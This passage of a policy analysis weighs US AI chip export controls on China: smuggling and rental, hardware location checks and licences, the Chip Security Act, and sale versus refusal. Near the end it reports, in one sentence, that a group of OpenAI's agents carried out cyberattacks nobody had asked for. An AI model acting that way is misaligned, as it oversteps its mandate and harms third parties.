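One downside is lost cooperation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, relative to other fields. Cao and colleagues found that American firms that used to work with Chinese inventors also filed fewer patents after Washington sanctioned companies in their field.

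Allies and third countries bear some of the cost. The Netherlands has lost sales of lithography machines, and data centres in Southeast Asia built partly for Chinese customers now need other customers. China's Commerce Ministry said in November 2026 that the rental rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but the data centres' search for new customers supports its claim.

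China has also retaliated by restricting materials that American industry needs. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, have given Beijing more leverage. It restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, in response to American tariffs rather than chip controls. When Washington agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. In October Beijing announced much broader restrictions, ten days after BIS had extended the Entity List to companies owned by firms already on it. Each government then suspended its measure for a year. The United States has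 therefore lost some of its controls, as well as access to materials, because of Chinese retaliation.

Beijing's restrictions can backfire too. Albertson and colleagues describe research by Alfaro and colleagues, which found that when China limited rare-earth exports in 2010, industries elsewhere that depended on these metals produced more inventions and exports.

### How much of the delay comes from the controls?

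The delay of about seven months calculated earlier comes from comparing China's compute with America's. The controls are responsible for only part of it, because American companies would probably have more chips even in a free market. Comparing China's actual compute with what it might have had without the controls would better isolate their effect.

At the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents. If China had kept a fifth of them, in line with its share of Nvidia's sales in the year to October 2023, it would have had 4.4 million. It could actually use about 3.1 million, or 1.4 million without smuggled and rented chips. The table uses the same formula and growth rates as before. It also includes a case where China's share is higher, since Chinese demand for AI chips might have grown faster than demand elsewhere.

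| China's share of world compute without controls | H100-equivalents | Delay from the controls so far | Delay if China had no smuggled or rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4 million | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| 30% | 6.6 million | 3 months | 6 months |

These rough estimates suggest that smuggling and renting had undone at least half of the controls' effect by the end of 2025. The controls' effect is probably growing. China seems likely to acquire about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, not counting rented chips. That is about a fifth of the 4.6 million it would have acquired with its old share of Nvidia's sales.

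The evidence is best on the quantity of compute. Sales figures, smugglers' prices and Moonshot's search for chips all indicate that China has less than it wants. Estimates of the effect on timing depend mostly on the formula and on what unnamed insiders expect. There is no good evidence that the controls have lowered the level of ability that Chinese developers will eventually reach. On one British hacking test, Moonshot's October model did about as well as an American model from June.

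The next releases from Moonshot and Z.ai may make the effect on timing clearer. Both companies face stronger safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot depends much more on rented foreign chips. If Moonshot's Kimi K4 falls much further behind its original schedule than Z.ai's GLM-5.5 does, the rental rule will be the most likely reason.

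## Can chips be built to enforce limits on their own use?

A chip that could show where it was, or that worked only with permission, would be much less useful to a smuggler. Researchers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued in a report for CNAS that many AI chips already contained much of the security hardware these mechanisms require. Location checks are the closest to use, and Congress may soon require some form of them. Designs that would limit how many chips can work together, or record what they compute, are still mostly proposals.

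### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification relies on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in four steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.
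4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables seldom run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests checking the result against network data, or using satellite links as well.

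The location estimate only has to distinguish a permitted country from a forbidden one. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 38 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shanghai. Checking a data centre in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, would require a much nearer server. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is in China, since network congestion also causes delays, but it gives an inspector a reason to investigate.

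The checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest annual figure is about $2 for each chip that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in use in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates it highly feasible, but estimates that it would take two to four years.

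The remaining security problem is that if someone extracted a chip's key, another device could answer in its place. According to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), Nvidia did not design its key system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel tested a way to identify chips without keys, using tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Their program makes parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip.

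Tee and Happel ran the program 480 times on 24 rented H200s. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs always did. But Nvidia sells millions of chips, and the test did not show whether fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, changes temperature or moves. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of even 1% would create an uncertainty of 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km by the formula above. The method may therefore be more useful for confirming a chip's identity than for measuring its distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) similarly proposes using timing differences to identify consumer graphics cards without the maker's keys.

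Location checks could reveal diversion, but only after someone installs the chips and connects them to a network, so they would not detect diverted chips in a warehouse or in transit. They also would not reveal rental, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is at its recorded location.

### Licences that expire

A chip could also be built to work only with a digital licence. It would generate a random number, which its owner would send to a licensing authority. The authority would sign the number and return it with permission to run for a certain time or perform a certain amount of computation. Once the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop. The owner could carry the licence to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined this idea in 2024 under the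 name offline licensing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which summarises the RAND study, notes that H100s already count the operations they perform. Extra logic could compare that count with a maximum set by a licence. An H100 running constantly at full speed would use up a licence for 10²² operations in about 58 days.

Licences would do more than location checks to stop the use of smuggled chips, because even a hidden chip would eventually need its licence renewed. A front company that looked legitimate to the authority could still get a licence, so someone would have to check the applicants and perhaps the chips' location. Licences also wouldn't stop a licensed owner from renting the chips to a Chinese customer, unless the terms forbade it.

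The quickest way to enforce limits would be to use firmware and the security hardware that chips already have, but a physical attack on a single component might defeat it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each new chip, so that an attacker would have to overcome many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would take up little space, but chipmakers would still have to add them to a future design, test them and persuade customers to buy a chip with an off-switch.

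### Limits on linked chips and records of their work

The RAND study also examined a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed with each other but not with chips outside the group. This design would target large training runs without restricting ordinary use.

Suppose the limit was a group of 256 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, the group would need about 36 years for a modern frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations. But it could train another DeepSeek-V3 in about 15 months, and its memory could hold 14 copies of Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter. An owner could run more copies by using more groups. The limit would also restrict reinforcement learning less, since separate groups can generate attempts at a task without exchanging much data.

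Records would let an auditor check a chip's use after the fact. The chip would log what it did, sign each entry and include in it a short digital summary of the previous one, so that changing an old entry would invalidate all the later ones. The auditor could then compare the log with what the owner had declared. H100s already count operations, memory accesses, data sent between chips and power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that counting operations for a regulator still needs research and development. A large undeclared training run would be much easier to spot in such a log than a small model writing propaganda.

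| Design | What it could stop | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Diversion, once the chips are online | Stored chips, lawful rental | Basic version works on H100s; wider use in one to four years |
| Expiring licences | Use of smuggled chips and other unlicensed use | Front companies that get licences, lawful rental | Firmware version possible soon; stronger version is a design |
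| Limits on linked chips | Very large training runs | Running models, small training runs | Proposal |
| Signed records | Large undeclared runs, if someone audits the logs | Small-scale use | Counters exist; reliable reporting needs research |

One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines all four functions. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. The second processor could enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on, and they could update the rules later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, sets out ways to build this into new chips or retrofit it to existing ones. It also describes using encryption to control which chips can form a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime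 for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends working on offline licences and fixed sets in the meantime.

### How much of the supply these features could reach

None of these features would affect Chinese-made chips, which ChinaTalk estimates provide 32% of the compute China can use. They would also do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered, because the owners have no reason to install an update that reports on them.

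Location checks are meant to stop chip smuggling. Without smuggled chips, China would have had about 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 3.1 million. By the delay formula used earlier, that would have put its developers about one month further behind, or 1.7 months if China had already lost its rented chips. These figures assume the checks catch every smuggled chip, so they are upper limits for the end of 2025.

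Location checks could matter more for Russia and Iran, because a check examines each chip separately and would work as well for a small cluster as for a large one. The checks would not cover gaming cards, which are enough for small open-weight models.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip.

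The Chip Security Act may not require any change to the chips themselves. Its definition of a security mechanism includes physical measures such as periodic audits, and the Commerce Department can choose which kind to require. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Rehman, who has no legal background, also thinks the deadlines are too long. They were shorter in the original bill.

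The Act is now part of the annual defence bill. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

Chip companies have argued that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act and a physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. But independent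 experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

Nvidia's actions also suggest that tracking is feasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks based on how long a chip's signals take to reach its servers, starting with Blackwell chips. However, the software is optional, and smugglers would be unlikely to install it.

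CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, accuses the trade associations of circular reasoning because they want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone deploys it worldwide. That is a fair reply to a demand for complete proof, but neither this argument nor the H100 demonstration shows that the checks would withstand a determined attacker.

### Kill switches and the backdoor dispute

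On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely, a capability known as a kill switch. It published no technical evidence. The suspicion also suited the Chinese government's effort to move Chinese buyers to domestic chips.

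Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against kill switches, saying that hackers and hostile governments could learn to use them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

These arguments apply much more to expiring licences than to location checks, because a chip that refuses to run without a licence has a kill switch. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and a fault in the licensing system could stop thousands of legitimate ones. Longer licences would reduce the risk of a sudden stoppage but also let smuggled chips run for longer.

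A location check only requires the chip to sign a number. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that neither the check nor the Act requires a backdoor or a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill that prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry that location checks are a first step toward stricter controls.

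The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks would give attackers a new way in. CAIS Action Fund replies that chips already transmit temperature and power data, so adding a location signal would require little change. This only partly answers the objection, because any code that responds to outside messages can contain errors, and customers can usually turn off optional reporting but could not turn off a mandatory check. The draft that CSIS describes directed the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the mechanism did not create exploitable weaknesses.

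Measuring a chip's location to within several hundred kilometres reveals little about its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that contacts the landmark, works out its own location and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Records of a chip's computation are more sensitive because they could expose a developer's training methods.

Trust may be the hardest problem to solve with engineering. According to Transformer, Nvidia fears that foreign customers who distrust its chips will buy from someone else. Huawei would benefit, although it can't yet make enough chips to meet demand in China.

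### Inspections and return requests

Governments can also look for missing chips without changing the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to check on exported chips, nine of which need no new feature in the chip. They rate in-person inspections, random return requests and delay-based location checks as highly effective, video inspections and customer checks as medium, and reviews of shipping documents as low. These ratings are the researchers' judgement and are not based on tests.

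Resale records are weak evidence because chips can pass through many small resellers, and a dishonest one can forge documents. On-site inspections are better evidence, but inspectors can also be fooled. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case set up non-working replica servers with copied serial numbers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works and to test a sample of chips by requesting a reply signed with the same built-in key that location checks use.

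With a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or another US office. If a share f of the chips is missing and BIS asks for n of them, then:

chance of discovering a missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of a company's chips were missing, 29 requests would give a 95% chance of choosing at least one missing chip. If 1% were missing, the same chance would take about 300 requests. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s a year because of faults, so a data centre with 10,000 chips might already swap 45 a year. Another 29 would be a manageable nuisance. Unlike a location check, this method also covers chips that are switched off.

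It does depend on an accurate register, which doesn't exist yet, and on embassies having trained staff and secure storage. BIS has little capacity to spare for this. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, almost twice its 2026 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not fill the gap. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors.

Inspectors can also only visit places they know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency now draws on a much wider range of information about each country.

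### Identity checks by cloud providers

For rented chips, it matters most who the customer is. A cloud provider can ask for a company's registration, owners, directors and intended use, and compare the names with the Entity List and other sanctions lists. Commercial software can search company records for hidden links to a listed firm. The November 2026 rule gives data centres abroad a strong reason to make these checks. Similar checks in the United States would help with chips rented there, which the rule appears not to cover.

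False identities are a serious weakness, and Anthropic says Chinese companies used them to get access to Claude for distillation. Renting hundreds of chips under a false name is harder than opening a chatbot account under one, because it involves contracts and large payments, but a front company with real offices and a plausible business can still pass as a legitimate customer.

Providers can also measure how much each customer uses:

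compute used = peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer with 750 H100s, just under the threshold in the November rule, would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at the speed DeepSeek achieved, or about 60% of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. An auditor could check the total against bills and power use. If the customer rented from several companies, none would see the full amount, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

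Usage audits work best against large training runs. A customer who rents 18 H100s to run Kimi K3 uses too little compute to stand out. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most dangerous uses, including weapons development, may not require exceptional amounts of compute either.

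## Should rivals be refused chips, sold weaker ones or rented access?

Refusing chips to China would probably protect the American lead better over the next two years than selling or renting them. By 2030 the lead may depend at least as much on how many chips China can make itself. The best policy depends partly on when a lead in AI will matter most, which nobody knows. It also depends on whether the Chinese government lets the chips in. When Washington offered to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government kept most of them out.

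### The case for refusal

Supporters of refusal think a lead in chips matters most when AI is beginning to speed up AI research, because the side with more chips can then run more AI systems as researchers. In an April 2025 policy paper, Anthropic estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and would give the first nation to develop it "a decisive strategic advantage". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy; the other half is to build more computing power in the United States and partner countries.

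The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the B30A, a version of Nvidia's B300 with half the performance at about half the price, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). IFP calculated that a Chinese company could buy twice as many chips and pay only about 20% more than an American company for an equally powerful training cluster. Selling a weaker chip therefore does little to limit the buyer unless the chip is also worse value for money.

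IFP assumed that American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and that the United States would get three-quarters of those that didn't go to China. It put China's own production at 167,000. If no American chips reached China, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power:

(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

Epoch AI now expects Huawei alone to make the equivalent of about 350,000 B300s in 2026. The last column of the table repeats IFP's calculation with that number.

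| American chips reaching China in 2026 | US advantage, IFP's estimate | US advantage with Epoch AI's figure for Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31-fold | 15-fold |
| Smuggled chips equal to 4% of planned US output | 12-fold | 8-fold |
| B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4-fold | 3.5-fold |

These ratios cover only the chips each country gains in one year and exclude rented chips. Even so, large sales would clearly shrink the American advantage under either estimate of Chinese production.

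Anthropic has a commercial interest in rivals being refused chips because it competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in comments reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Refusing rivals chips would also leave American AI companies with less competition for them while memory is scarce.

### The case for sales

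Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on technology, favour selling to China. A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia has less to spend on Huawei's chips, which leaves Huawei with less money for research. The buyer's engineers also keep writing programs for Nvidia's software instead of helping Huawei improve its own. If relations worsen, Washington can threaten to stop sales. The Cipher Brief describes conditional sales as an attempt to keep some leverage by controlling access.

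This argument is strongest if AI progresses gradually. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper by Rhodium Group, which studies China's economy, says Huang's side regards AI that improves AI as another step in normal development. If that view is right, a few months' lead would matter less than a lasting place in the Chinese market. Nvidia would profit directly from that market, and the US government takes 25% of each H200 sale.

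IFP replies that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so Nvidia's sales would hardly reduce Huawei's. That was still true in late 2026, although competition might have stopped Huawei from raising its prices. This argument will be weaker if Huawei overcomes its memory shortage.

*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that China came to lead in batteries, drones and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls. Feith also warns that selling China more chips could reduce American companies' sales of cloud services and AI models, because Chinese competitors would use the chips to offer their own.

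The leverage from sales is limited too. A government that stops selling chips can prevent a rival from expanding, but the chips it has already sold keep working for years.

### The case for rental

A rented chip stays in the provider's data centre, so the provider can monitor the customer and cut off its access immediately. Washington can also supervise a large American cloud company more easily than a small reseller in Southeast Asia. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies, which would gain the revenue.

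A company that rents chips keeps whatever it trains, so cutting off its access after a five-week training run would stop only the next one. Rental therefore gives more leverage over a company that needs computing power every day to serve customers than over one that needs it for a single training run. Feith objects to rental because China gets most of the strategic benefit even if the chips are in Virginia.

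### What Beijing wants

China's government opposes being refused American chips but does not want to depend on them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called his appeal further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. The Foreign Ministry called it fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

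Beijing has restricted purchases of the chips Washington offered. It has been more open to renting access to chips, and objected to the new US limits on rentals. These positions are consistent if Beijing wants Chinese companies to have foreign computing power while Huawei keeps its domestic customers.

### What happened to the H200

Trump approved H200 exports to China in December 2025, and by May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips. But every purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In mid-July a US official told Congress that very few had shipped.

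Beijing loosened its block slightly in August, and ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. Regulators told buyers to keep most of their permitted chips outside the mainland, mainly in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. By November Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland, or 4% of the roughly one million the licences allowed.

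AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that would buy about 70,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong were probably still unsold. Both this article and Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) report that Nvidia said in November it had stopped the shipments, did not explain why, and left them out of its next forecast.

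American delays may explain part of the shortfall, but the main obstacle was in Beijing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

This is a problem for the sales argument, because a seller cannot make a buyer dependent on goods that the buyer's government refuses. In August, James (2026) concluded in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 had arrived too late to win back a market that Chinese chips had taken over. Supporters of sales could reply that earlier American bans taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia. That may be true, but selling chips now would not make Beijing willing to rely on Nvidia again.

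Beijing's block does not show that Chinese companies can do without American chips, because smuggled and rented chips, most of them American, supply about half of their computing power. Feith suggests that some people in Beijing may have been holding out for the better Blackwell chips, or may have thought Chinese companies could already get better chips by other routes. IFP predicted in 2025 that Beijing would relax its import restrictions once demand exceeded Huawei's supply. The August loosening fits that prediction but was very small.

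Even full use of the licences would have changed the overall balance only modestly. If the earlier estimates are right and rentals have not changed, Chinese companies will have access to roughly four million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Under the delay formula, another million would mean their models arrived about a month sooner.

### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including chips abroad. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington restricts remote access, stops most smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium considers it necessary to act against smuggling and unregulated rental in both scenarios.

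The American advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 under the transactional policy, but rises from sixfold to twelvefold that year under the strict one. Its size by 2030 depends on Chinese production.

| Policy | Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2030 | China's computing power as a share of America's | Delay by the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 5-fold | 20% | 7 months |
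| Transactional | Strong | 3-fold | 33% | 5 months |
| Strict | Weak | 17-fold | 6% | 12 months |
| Strict | Strong | 5-fold | 20% | 7 months |

The last column assumes that algorithms still improve sixfold a year in 2030 and that China's computing power triples each year. Both rates could be very different by then.

Domestic production matters so much because of how the ratio works:

US advantage = US computing power ÷ (Chinese-made chips + foreign chips China can use)

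If Washington cuts off most foreign chips, almost all of China's supply is made in China. Going from weak to strong domestic production then more than triples that supply and reduces the American advantage from 17-fold to fivefold. Under the transactional policy, foreign chips make up a large part of China's supply whether domestic production is weak or strong, so the same growth in production changes the American advantage much less.

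If US computing power is the same in every case, strong domestic chip production gives China extra computing power equal to about 14% of America's by 2030. Access to foreign chips adds about the same amount. The United States therefore has the same fivefold advantage under a strict policy with strong Chinese production as under a transactional policy with weak Chinese production.

Refusing to sell chips to China may make strong Chinese production more likely, if it leads Beijing and Chinese companies to invest more in domestic chips. But Chinese chipmakers also need foreign machines. IFP wants to ban all exports to China of the deep ultraviolet immersion machines used to make advanced chips, and Feith says chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue. A government could sell China chips but not these machines.

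According to the delay formula, a twelvefold advantage in 2027 would delay rivals only about two months longer than a sevenfold one. The case for refusal is much stronger if AI agents take over most AI research, because the formula would then understate the delay. The disagreement over refusal is therefore largely about how soon, and how suddenly, AI will automate its own development.

Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers will probably lead to an inconsistent mix of the two policies.

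### Can the United States slow down alone?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
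2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify it.

Amodei says that before the third step, American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed down more, he argues, those projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps give China military dominance. In this argument, chip controls give American companies time to be cautious.

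The time available seems too short for what Amodei wants. He writes that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but most tests put Chinese models four to eight months behind. By the delay formula, a lead of one year needs an 18-fold advantage in computing power, about what Rhodium forecasts for 2030 with strict enforcement and weak Chinese production. Two years would need a 324-fold advantage:

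18² = 324

If rivals learned of better algorithms six months late, a sevenfold advantage would be enough for one year, though two years would still require more than a hundredfold advantage. Controls and secrecy could plausibly provide the first year, but the second would almost certainly need China's agreement.

Slowing American AI developers might also slow Chinese ones, who learn from American discoveries and distil American models. The size of this effect depends on how many discoveries Chinese developers make themselves, but Amodei's limit probably overstates how fast they would catch up.

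### Do controls make an agreement harder?

In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei's proposals inflame relations with the country whose help the United States most needs. Shultz also says Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers are indifferent to losing control of AI. Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times similarly complained that Amodei wants China to cooperate while he tries to widen the American lead over it.

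A larger American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Beijing might think its time to act was running out, and cites a 2025 warning that China could act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard also asks what kind of lead Amodei means, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or drones.

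Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The United States and China have cooperated somewhat while export controls were in place, including through agreements on AI incidents and military decisions, but neither agreement required either side to give up computing power.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) say they think China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's progress unless both sides agree to slow down. Such a threat works only if Washington can also withdraw it. The bills before Congress would make chip controls more durable but harder for a president to trade away.

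### Limits that both sides could check

An agreement would need something inspectors could count, and chips are easier to count than algorithms or researchers. Governments could declare their large data centres, register the chips inside and let inspectors check a sample. For new chips, inspectors could compare the register with the output of the few factories that make advanced logic and memory.

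Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI's estimates of the number smuggled into China range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.3 million would be enough for 13 clusters, each able to train a frontier model. Lawful sales and rentals would leave better records than smuggling, so refusing chips to rivals could make a later agreement harder to verify if it pushed more buyers towards smugglers.

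The two sides would also have to decide what to limit. Freezing each country's total would keep China far behind, so Salib thinks China would reject it. Equal totals would require the United States to give up most of its advantage. A limit on the size of each training run would treat both countries alike, but the one with more chips could still run more experiments and more AI researchers.

Any limit on training would also have to fall over time. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year. Negotiators would need to lower the limit often, or add a limit on how many chips each side could use for research.

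### Which adversaries each policy reaches

Most of this debate concerns China, because other adversaries lack the chips to train frontier models. The effect on them is mostly indirect.

| Policy | China's leading developers | Russia, Iran and North Korea | Criminals and propagandists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Fewer chips and probably later models | Makes large clusters very hard to get, but small orders can slip through | Delays the next open-weight models |
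| Sale to China | More chips, as far as Beijing allows | May benefit from resale | Get better open-weight models sooner |
| Rental through US cloud companies | More computing power, which the provider can withdraw | Could try to rent through front companies | Get better open-weight models sooner |
| Negotiated limits | Smaller or fewer large training runs | No direct effect unless they join or suppliers refuse them | Delays the next open-weight models |

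Chips sold to China could be resold. Chinese companies already advertise restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through Hong Kong, where the unsold H200s are in storage. There is no public evidence that anyone has diverted those H200s, but a few dozen would be enough to run the best open-weight models.

None of these policies can remove models that people have already downloaded, such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3. A lead can still help defenders if they use it to prepare before rivals publish similar models. For example, a company whose new model is good at hacking could give software makers early access so they can find and fix flaws before the model's general release. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others misuse or build carelessly.

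The security benefit of delaying rivals depends on how quickly people install fixes for vulnerabilities. Chip export controls had probably delayed Chinese models by only one and a half to three months by the end of 2025. That is plenty of time to update a web browser, but a power company may need years to replace old control equipment.
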